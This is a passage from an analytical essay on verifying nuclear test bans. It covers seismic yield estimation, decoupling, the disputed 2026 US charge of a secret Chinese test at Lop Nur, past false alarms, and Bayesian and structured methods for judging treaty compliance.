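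The two sides also recorded chemical explosions of known size in September 1987. In the list published by Khalturin and colleagues, two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, while a 20-ton charge that blew out of the ground produced only 2.7. Even at a calibrated site, an analyst has to know how well the rock contained an explosion to estimate its yield from its magnitude.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, with seismic instruments and with a method called CORRTEX. For CORRTEX, a team lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Unlike a distant seismic measurement, this doesn't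 rely on a signal that passes through the mantle, but for an explosion near 150 kilotons, a mistake of one meter in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The United States classified its analyses of the on-site measurements. A later unclassified study of the P waves put the Soviet explosion of 14 September at about 112 kilotons. Under the two published formulas, an analyst who applied the Nevada numbers to a Semipalatinsk test of that size would have estimated about 360 kilotons. But the 112-kiloton figure also came from seismic waves, so it does not independently confirm the correction.

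Soviet and Russian disclosures provide a better public check. Howe and colleagues found that yields announced by Russia in the early 1990s fit their own formula for Semipalatinsk very well. But a government could have understated all its yields by the same factor and they would still fit. The on-site measurement was valuable because it gave American analysts a yield they had measured themselves. In 1990 the United States withdrew the charge.

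Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials misrepresented the measurement problem to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had a stake in the argument. But the Reagan administration openly opposed further limits on testing, and Barker's testimony fits the accusation. Other officials may simply have trusted a formula that worked well in Nevada. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification that September.

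## Weak signals read as secret nuclear tests

In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, both governments agreed that the Soviet Union had set off nuclear explosions and argued only about their size. Under a ban on all nuclear explosions, such as the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, an accuser first has to show that a nuclear explosion took place. A very small test shakes the ground about as much as a large quarry blast or a minor earthquake. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, and the main evidence it made public was a magnitude 2.75 tremor.

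### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts first work out where the event happened. Seismic waves reach different stations at different times, and only certain places fit all the arrival times. If a weak event shows up clearly at only one station, analysts have to estimate its distance from the delay between the compressional waves and the slower shear waves, and its direction from tiny differences in timing across a group of instruments. For a source 720 kilometers away, an error of five degrees in the direction shifts the estimated location by about 63 kilometers.

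Depth can rule out a test, because nobody can put a bomb 20 kilometers underground. But analysts need nearby seismic stations to measure depth well. On the day of the alleged Chinese test, an unrelated earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck the same region. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) gives the US Geological Survey's depth for it as 10 kilometers. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the international monitoring network's bulletin lists what is evidently the same earthquake at a depth of zero. Both figures look like default values, used because the data could not determine the depth.

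The type of wave is a better clue. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and so produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves. Analysts therefore compare the strength of the two. But an earthquake radiates unevenly, and stations in some directions may record strong compressional waves and hardly any shear waves. Several stations on different sides of the event would reveal this, but the waves from a weak event may not reach them.

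Analysts can also compare a signal with recordings of past events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) does this for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site. Its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's old nuclear tests. At magnitude 2.75, the ground moves about 110 times less than at magnitude 4.8, and noise hides much of the detail. According to a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, quoted in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), good recordings of earlier tests, where they exist, can help detect new explosions of a few tons or less. This works best if the new explosion is close to an old one.

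A seismic event's closeness to a test site is, by itself, weak evidence of a nuclear test. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing.

Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To tell the difference, monitors look for radioactive gases, above all xenon, which can leak through cracks in the rock and drift for hundreds of kilometers. But the gas may stay underground, and the most useful form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so even a clear detection is evidence of a test only if the gas could plausibly have drifted from a test site.

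### How a cavity muffles a test

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in close contact with the rock. The shock crushes the surrounding rock and sends strong waves into the ground. If the device goes off in the middle of a large chamber instead, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls. In a big enough chamber, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock flexes and springs back. Much less of the energy then travels away as seismic waves, an effect specialists call decoupling.

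The largest recorded reduction in signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to the 2012 National Academies report that Liang summarizes. The report gives a factor of 20 to 40 for other rock. A tunnel reduces the signal less than a round chamber does. Kitov cites chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities, where the signal fell by a factor of only 5 to 10.

The table applies these factors to a 300-ton device. The magnitudes come from the published formula for Semipalatinsk and are only a rough guide for a test in China.

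| Where the device explodes | Reduction | Apparent yield | Approximate magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact with the rock | None | 300 tons | 4.1 |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 | 60 tons | 3.5 |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 10 | 30 tons | 3.3 |
| Chamber in hard rock | 20 | 15 tons | 3.1 |
| Chamber in hard rock | 40 | 7.5 tons | 2.9 |
| Chamber in salt | 70 | 4.3 tons | 2.7 |

Decoupling requires a large underground cavity. Kitov estimates that one about 20 meters in radius could hide a test of about one kiloton. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 300-ton test would require a radius of about 13 meters, which would mean removing some 10,000 cubic meters of rock. Kitov also points out that vaporized material can seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Leaks are less likely in salt, which seals better than hard rock.

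The possibility of decoupling also makes an accusation hard to disprove. An accuser can treat almost any weak tremor near a test site as a much larger explosion muffled by a cavity, and read the weakness of the signal as evidence of the muffling.

### Earlier alarms

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, which monitored the atmosphere for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear fireball flashes twice because its shock wave briefly blocks the light from inside. Earlier double flashes of this kind had come from nuclear tests. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly with South African help. Both countries had joined the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, so a test by either would have violated it.

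A White House panel led by MIT professor Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded it differently, in a way that did not fit earlier tests, and searches had found no convincing evidence of fallout. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, partly because underwater microphones had picked up a sound that seemed to match the flash. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

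In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reexamined the underwater recordings and pointed to radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which was consistent with fallout from a test at that time and place. The panel was right that one odd satellite reading could mislead, but its explanation required a meteoroid to produce a signal like that of a nuclear flash by chance, and it left the other signals to be explained as coincidences. The flash was probably a nuclear test, though the United States has never officially said so.

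On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic test site. American officials had already noticed activity at the site and mistakenly suspected a nuclear test, which would have broken the commitment Russia made when it signed the test ban a year earlier. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

Better analysis put the event under the Kara Sea, well over 100 kilometers from the test site. The seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim found that its shear waves were too strong for an explosion, and others found a smaller event at about the same place a few hours later, as expected from an aftershock. That November the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear, although its advisers would not say for certain that it was an earthquake. Real activity at the test site had made an unrelated tremor look suspicious. Analysts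 could correct the mistake within months because the event was large enough for several stations to record.

De Geer made another accusation in 2012. He argued that North Korea had secretly conducted two small nuclear tests in 2010, based on traces of radioactive xenon and other fission products that stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had picked up that spring. His argument was serious because reactors could not easily explain the mixture of isotopes. But he had no seismic signal to support it, and seismologists who searched the records found no sign of an explosion of the size he proposed.

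In 2015 two other researchers reported a tiny tremor near the North Korean test site on 12 May 2010, which seemed to be the missing signal. Kim, Richards and colleagues then compared its compressional and shear waves with those of known events and concluded in 2017 that it was an earthquake. The seismic studies make the claim of a test unlikely but do not completely exclude one, because a very small or well-muffled test might have left no readable signal. North Korea, unlike China, has not signed the test ban, though UN resolutions had already forbidden it to test.

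### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear tests. According to Michigan Public (2026), he said China had already set off nuclear explosions and was preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", and that "one such yield-producing nuclear test" took place on 22 June 2020. His wording leaves unclear whether the 2020 test had a yield in that range. He also said China had used decoupling to hide its tests.

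A US State Department report of August 2019 had already expressed "concerns" about Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. According to Liang, the new charge was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

China's foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The charge was therefore useful to the American government, but China also had a reason to test. It had conducted only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and was expanding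 and modernizing its arsenal.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometers away at Lop Nur, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. He also would not give the size of the alleged test.

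### What the seismic stations recorded

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the treaty's monitoring network, although the treaty is not in force. On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO (2026) stated that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time in question. Eleven days later, CTBTO added that it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 09:18 universal time. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. These events were far smaller, so CTBTO could not determine their cause from its data.

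The two statements are compatible, since the network would not call a tremor "consistent with" a nuclear test if it was too weak to classify. But the second statement makes the American account harder to interpret. Its coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi 2026) puts both more than 100 kilometers from the test site.

SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a German research institute's analysis that takes the charge seriously, instead places the event beneath the test site and suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. A collapse would have to happen in the same place as the explosion. The published coordinates do not support this explanation, but they do not rule it out, because errors of several degrees in direction could account for the 60 kilometers. A collapse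 would also work against anyone trying to muffle a test, because it produces its own seismic waves.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, analyzed the signal independently. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as explosions tend to produce. It warned that natural earthquakes can look similar in data from only one high-quality station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. According to Liang, NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

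This is the best public evidence for the American charge, but it is weak. The Kara Sea event was more than half a magnitude unit larger, and analysts needed several stations to clear up the confusion. The Chinese event may also have been a non-nuclear explosion. SWP thinks the double signal does not fit an earthquake or a typical mining blast, but NORSAR did not rule out an earthquake.

Kitov searched for other weak events in the region by comparing the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June with the signals of 76 earlier events, a method that can find signals ordinary processing misses. The search found 30 probable events in the three days, whereas the network's reviewed bulletin listed only one. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 expected if the events had occurred at random times. Kitov concluded from the timing that most were probably mining or other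 industrial blasts. If Kitov's times are in universal time, as the bulletin's are, the alleged test also occurred during those hours.

Human analysts have not yet reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the alleged test. The search covered an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometers, but each earlier event can help detect only new events near it, sometimes only those within a few kilometers. The search could easily have missed a test in a place with no similar past event. Still, Kitov's result shows that the region produces many weak tremors that never appear in the official bulletin, and in a large enough collection of tremors, a few will look like explosions by chance.

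### Could it have been a 300-ton test?

NORSAR estimated that the signal corresponded to an explosion of 3 to 15 tons in close contact with the rock, according to Osugi. A 300-ton device would produce a signal of that size if decoupling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 100. A chamber in hard rock or salt could achieve that reduction, but an ordinary tunnel probably could not. The test alleged by the United States is therefore physically possible.

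But the same signal fits a wide range of yields. By the Semipalatinsk formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons without decoupling. A decoupling factor of 10 would raise that to about 54 tons, a factor of 40 to about 220, and a factor of 70 to about 380. The 5-ton estimate is itself uncertain. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the signal might correspond to tens of tons or, if the test took place in a large cavity, hundreds of tons and perhaps even a kiloton.

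The type of rock affects these estimates. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, write that Lop Nur's geology suits decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, for which the factor would be no more than about 40. A salt lake also may not have a salt layer thick enough for a large chamber. Unless China dug a chamber in a suitable salt deposit, the factor of 70 is too high.

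SWP multiplies an American estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is large only if someone muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think someone did is the belief that it was a secret nuclear test. Without that assumption, the signal matches a chemical blast of about 10 tons, which is ordinary in mining.

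Satellite images were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They pointed out that China could have tested in another part of the site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving visible traces. A chamber for a 300-ton test would also have taken a long time to dig, so workers might already have removed much of the rock by March. Images from the preceding years would be a better check, though digging an ordinary tunnel also leaves piles of rock.

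Analysts have reported that China has since built new tunnels, roads and storage for high explosives at Lop Nur, and SWP counts these among the reasons for suspicion. The construction shows that China wants the site to be ready for some kind of use, but it is weak evidence of what happened in June 2020. SWP acknowledges that there has been similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

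### Intent and law

If China set off a nuclear explosion of hundreds of tons in a specially built chamber, it did so deliberately. But a smaller yield could have been an accident. Weapons designers run safety tests to check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if part of its conventional explosive goes off. Rodgers and Bermudez recall that one American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Such an accident would not be cheating, although a government that knew about it and denied it would be lying.

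China's legal obligations are less clear than the accusation implies, because it has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it. As a signatory, it has only the lighter duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A deliberate nuclear test would very probably breach even that duty, since the treaty is meant to prevent such tests.

The governments might also disagree about whether an extremely small experiment counts as a nuclear explosion, a term the treaty does not define. The United States holds that it includes any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties shared this understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the definition unsettled and want the five recognized nuclear powers to agree on one. A definition would be useful for experiments that release almost no nuclear energy,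 but it would not settle the dispute over the 2020 event, which is about what happened, because nobody could seriously argue that a 300-ton nuclear blast was permitted.

### What newer evidence adds

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study decoupling. The agency in charge of American nuclear weapons said it had placed seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors and electromagnetic sensors around the explosion, and had added tracer substances to study how gases escape (NNSA, 2026). Its announcement describes decoupling as the type of test that the United States "determined that China conducted", but gives no new evidence for that determination.

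Three weeks later, Matthew Napoli, a deputy head of the agency, said that a large charge in an artificial chamber 300 meters underground had produced valuable data, according to *美国在內华达州实施爆炸以演练侦测秘密核试验* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Neither account includes measurements.

The results could help analysts predict what a muffled explosion looks like, but analysts will have to be careful when applying them to China. American analysts once overestimated the yields of Soviet tests because they relied on a formula from Nevada, and rock at Lop Nur may also muffle an explosion differently. The experiment also cannot make up for the lack of recordings from close to Lop Nur in 2020. At best, it might show that the signal recorded in Kazakhstan fits a decoupled explosion better than an earthquake, or the reverse.

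The public evidence is too weak to support Yeaw's confidence in the charge, though the United States may have secret intelligence that does. SWP, which urges Germany to take the accusation seriously, still called the evidence inconclusive in August 2026. It also argues that the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation makes the charge more credible. The missing explanation adds only a little support, because a government may keep its nuclear test site closed whether or not it has cheated. The Biden administration invited China and Russia to send observers to the Nevada site, and both declined.

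China could do more to clear itself by publishing recordings from its own seismometers. Stations close to the event could locate it far more accurately than one station 720 kilometers away, and their recordings might show whether the event was at a mine, on a fault or under the test site. Outsiders would have to trust that the recordings were genuine, though they could check them against the signal from Kazakhstan.

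If the test ban were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification or request an on-site inspection. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas from the event, and inspectors who arrived now would be far too late to detect xenon. But a nuclear explosion leaves long-lived radioactive material underground, and inspectors who knew where to drill could still find it. They would first need a more precise location, because the two estimated locations are 60 kilometers apart.

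## How analysts tell error, disagreement and cheating apart

A weak tremor near a nuclear test site could be an earthquake, a mining blast or a secret test. An analyst who looks only for signs of cheating will usually find some, because cheating and innocent activity leave much of the same evidence. Analysts can guard against this mistake by first listing the possible explanations and the evidence they would expect from each, then looking for evidence that would fit some explanations but not others.

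Evidence is "diagnostic" only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Richards Heuer made this argument to CIA analysts in articles written between 1978 and 1986, which he later revised and collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares most evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

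| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural event | Similar events in the region, including some far from any military site | Fresh fission gases that drifted from the site |
| Instrument error | The same method also finds "violations" where there are none | A different kind of sensor gives the same result |
| Lawful activity | A design that suits the stated purpose | A design that suits only the banned purpose |
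| Different reading of the rule | The state acts fairly openly and defended its reading before the dispute | It had accepted the other reading, or it hides the facts |
| Unintended breach | A small or brief excess that the state corrects | Years of planning, or repetition after a warning |
| Cheating | Officials knew of the breach and hid or denied it | Officials volunteered the facts before anyone asked |

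The second row helped to clear the Soviet Union of the charge of testing above 150 kilotons, because the same seismic methods also put some American tests over the limit. The last two rows distinguish between accounts of the launchers that the Soviet Union dismantled behind schedule in 1976, which differ on whether Soviet officials reported the delay before the Americans asked about it.

More than one explanation can be true of the same case. A poor instrument can make a real breach look larger than it is, and a state can invent a different reading of the treaty to excuse a breach after the other side has detected it. It therefore helps to establish what happened first, then what the treaty requires, and finally whether any breach was deliberate.

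Missing evidence also matters. Heuer told analysts to ask of each explanation, "what should I expect to be seeing or not seeing?" He also warned them not to rule out deception just because they had found no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. That advice is sound, but it can make suspicion impossible to refute. A failed search should still lower suspicion, and should lower it more if the search was likely to have found any cheating.

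### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose monitors record 1,000 ambiguous events, of which 2 are secret tests. Their method flags 95 percent of real tests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 998 events.

1. Of the 2 tests, the method flags 1.9 on average.
2. Of the 998 other events, it flags about 20.
3. An alarm is therefore right 1.9 times out of 21.9, or about 9 percent of the time.

The method is good, but innocent events outnumber tests by 499 to 1. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states more generally that alarms become unreliable once the expected number of false alarms is comparable to the expected number of true ones.

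The CIA analyst Zlotnick described a convenient way to do the same calculation in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. An analyst multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is. Here the starting odds are 2 to 998 and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, so the new odds are about 1 to 10.5, which is again 9 percent. If a second, independent method of the same quality also raises an alarm, multiplying by 47.5 again gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent.

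This gain depends on the second method making different mistakes from the first. Two analyses of one station's recording may both fail because an earthquake sent unusually weak shear waves toward that station. The table shows what happens when the second method repeats some of the first's false alarms but still catches 95 percent of the tests the first caught.

| Share of the first method's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Chance that an event flagged by both is a test |
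|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.4 | 82% |
| 10% | 2 | 47% |
| 50% | 10 | 15% |
| 100% | 20 | 8% |

A second opinion on the same data is therefore worth much less than a weaker signal of a different kind, such as radioactive gas.

There may also be several innocent explanations, and the evidence may rule out only some of them. In Zlotnick's example, a big power moves troops toward a small neighbor. The movement makes invasion look likely if the alternative is calm, but not if the alternative is a bluff, since a bluffing power would move troops too. Similarly, seismic waves that look like an explosion's are good evidence against an earthquake but poor evidence against a mining blast. If 100 of the 998 innocent events were blasts, and the method flagged half of them, only about 3 percent of alarms would be right.

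The figure of 2 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Treaty history offers some guidance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one allegation of secret, serious noncompliance by a state, over the 9M729 missile, under the three US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties with extensive monitoring (the INF Treaty, START and New START). But the count leaves out undetected cheating, and good monitoring may have kept cheating rare under those treaties, so it would be a mistake to apply the count to an agreement that relies on distant sensors.

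People tend to neglect base rates. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes an experiment about an American pilot who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80 percent of the time in trials, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly report 12 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so a report of a Cambodian plane is right only 41 percent of the time. Most people ignore the mix of aircraft, but they pay more attention when told instead that the Vietnamese commit 85 percent of the attacks, because this sounds like a cause. Compliance analysts probably make a similar mistake when they give weight to "this government has cheated before" and forget that most tremors in the region have innocent causes.

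### Evidence of intent

If the facts and the rule are clear and the state has broken the rule, analysts still have to use several kinds of evidence to judge whether it did so knowingly.

Concealment is the most obvious sign of cheating and probably the most overrated. Armed forces routinely hide lawful programs, so it helps to compare how the same state treats weapons that no treaty limits. Concealment is stronger evidence when it covers the quantity that the treaty restricts and little else, which was not clearly true of Soviet encryption. Open activity can also mislead. According to the United States, Russia flew the 9M729 at a site where it also carried out lawful tests, which provided cover.

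A project's cost can show that a state acted knowingly, because few governments build something huge and expensive by accident. If a lawful version would have cost about the same, the state's choice of the unlawful one needs explaining. But cost is a poor guide to why a state wanted the project. American officials who overlooked the savings from building the radar at Krasnoyarsk misjudged the Soviet Union's motive.

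Analysts also ask how well an object fits its stated lawful purpose. A very bad fit is strong evidence that the stated purpose is false. A moderately bad fit is only weak evidence, because governments often buy equipment that does its job badly. A good fit does not clear the state if the object suits the banned purpose equally well.

A state's statements during negotiations can show how it read the treaty before it had any conduct to defend. The Soviet Union openly rejected the American definition of a heavy missile, which is evidence against deceit over the SS-19. Such evidence loses value with time, however. Zlotnick pointed out that governments reconsider their decisions, so an honest assurance may be false a month later.

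Analysts also consider how a state responds to questions. A guilty state will usually refuse an inspection, but an innocent one may also refuse, to protect other secrets or to avoid setting a precedent. If 95 percent of guilty states and 80 percent of innocent ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is only 1.19, and a refusal raises an estimated 82 percent probability of cheating to 84 percent. A false answer about something the state must know is much stronger evidence of cheating, although the official who gives it may believe it. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, notes that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively.

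A state's conduct after an accusation is especially hard to interpret, because the accusation may have caused it. A state that stops construction may be giving up a forbidden project or trying to keep the dispute from hindering other negotiations.

### How analysts misread the other side

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into their existing image of another state, especially when the information is ambiguous. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships on their way to invade Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for either plan, so the sighting seemed to confirm what they expected.

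Jervis didn't think it was always irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs, since nobody could revise a well-supported view over every stray fact. He observed that Churchill interpreted Nazi actions to fit his beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill was right because his beliefs were better. An analyst who distrusted the Soviet Union in 1983 was right about the radar, but the same distrust helped a mistaken charge about nuclear yields persist for years.

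An analyst's existing view of a country can also affect which evidence the analyst believes. Zlotnick noted that analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba had trouble believing refugees who said they had seen them. Because the analysts doubted these reports, the reports could do little to change their view.

People are also too quick to explain conduct by character. *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (CIA, 1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, explains that people attribute other people's behavior to character and their own to circumstances, partly because they know their own circumstances much better. During the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed Russian arrogance. In a treaty dispute, this bias can lead Americans to see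 a Soviet delay as contempt for the treaty when they would blame a similar American delay on budget problems.

Analysts can also mistakenly see central planning behind another government's actions. Londoners in the Second World War saw patterns in the German bombing and chose where to live accordingly, but later study showed that the hits fell almost at random. Heuer listed accidents, blunders, badly executed orders and bargaining between agencies among the causes that analysts underrate. A breach may begin in a design bureau or a shipyard whose managers never read the treaty. That explanation is less convincing if the conduct continues after the leadership has received a complaint.

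Governments also assume that the other side shares their understanding. Jervis suggested that people who have spent a long time on a decision expect others to find its meaning obvious, and that states which do not hide their intentions expect others to perceive them correctly. Negotiators are especially prone to this because, after months of argument over a clause, they know what they meant by it. When the other side departs from that meaning, they may see a broken promise instead of a different interpretation.

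### Does a structured method help?

Heuer turned his advice into an eight-step procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A group of analysts with different outlooks lists the possible explanations and then the evidence, including assumptions and the absence of expected evidence. They draw a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and mark whether each item fits each explanation. They delete items that fit every explanation and rank the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them, not by how much supports them. Finally, they check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items, report the likelihood of every explanation, and say what future events would change their minds.

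The National Academies relay the objection that the ranking step ignores how plausible an explanation was beforehand, which is the mistake in the pilot example. A count of contradictions can also include the same error twice if two pieces of evidence come from one sensor. Heuer did suggest an optional refinement that replaces the marks with probabilities, which is close to Zlotnick's method.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomized test with fifty analysts in training at a British intelligence organization. Half learned the method, known as ACH, in a half-day session and then used it. All fifty had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The correct answer was a tribe that made up 30 percent of the population, and the probability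 that he belonged to it was 46 percent.

| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts pay more attention to diagnostic evidence and less to base rates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by contradictory evidence alone, as Heuer intended. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the same analysts' probability estimates and found that the ACH group's were less coherent and slightly less accurate. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent failures of ACH.

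Other tests of ACH are hardly more encouraging. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either ACH instruction or general information about bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so ACH had little bias to correct. Dhami and colleagues review an earlier study of 24 people, which found that ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts. Artner, Girven and Bruce write in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies increasingly use such techniques but don't systematically evaluate them.

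These results are a good reason to distrust the scoring. They are weaker evidence about the first step, coming up with explanations, because the British experiment gave the analysts all four. In a real dispute, analysts have to think of the mining blast or the biased formula themselves, and a procedure that makes them search for innocent explanations could help even if its scoring is poor.

Considering alternative explanations may not overcome loyalty to an employer. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which mock expert witnesses leaned toward whichever side had hired them. Neither asking them to consider evidence for both views nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the bias. Analysts who judge treaty compliance may have the same bias, because they also work for one of the parties.

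### How much proof to demand

These cautions could make a government too slow to accuse another of cheating. A state that cheats will try to make its conduct appear to have an innocent explanation, and an analyst who insists on ruling out every such explanation may never report a violation. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a state can conceal while party to a treaty.

Stricter standards do miss more tests. If monitors act only when both methods in the earlier example raise an alarm, they catch 90 percent of tests instead of 95. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of removing nearly all the false alarms, but the 95 percent figure holds only if the tester does nothing to weaken the signal. If muffling cuts each method's chance of detecting a test to 50 percent, requiring both leaves only a 25 percent chance of catching it. And if muffling defeats both methods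 at once, using a second method adds little protection.

Whether to risk more false alarms or more missed detections depends on the harm each would do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a study of automatic safety controls, contrasts a system that takes over a fighter jet to avoid a crash with an elevator door. The jet's system must rarely act unnecessarily, or it will ruin missions and pilots will not trust it. The elevator door can stop fairly often when no one is there, but it must not fail to stop for a passenger.

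The same reasoning gives a threshold for an accusation. Let *p* be the probability that the state is cheating, *F* the harm from a false charge and *M* the harm from letting real cheating pass. Accusing is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false charge is four times as harmful, for instance because it would destroy a useful treaty, the threshold is 80 percent. If missing the violation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent.

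This formula holds only if a correct accusation prevents the harm. Often it doesn't, as when Russia kept deploying the 9M729 despite accusations. If the two errors are equally harmful but an accusation would avert only half the damage, *M* falls by half and the threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Jervis thought that statesmen imagine hostile plans more often than they overlook real ones. He gave no count of cases, and he added that correcting this tendency might not help them, because wrongly trusting an enemy could do more harm than an unnecessary arms race. This is a fair defense of suspicion, but it justifies precautions more readily than public accusations. A government can watch a site more closely or prepare a response without claiming to know what happened there.

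The threshold also depends on the response. A private question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is a twentieth of the harm from missing a violation, asking is worthwhile at any probability above about 5 percent, so a single alarm with a 9 percent chance of being right is enough. At 82 percent, a public accusation makes sense unless a false one would do more than about four and a half times as much harm as a missed violation. Leaving the treaty is harder to undo, so it should require a higher probability.

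## Consultative commissions, agreed statements and counting rules

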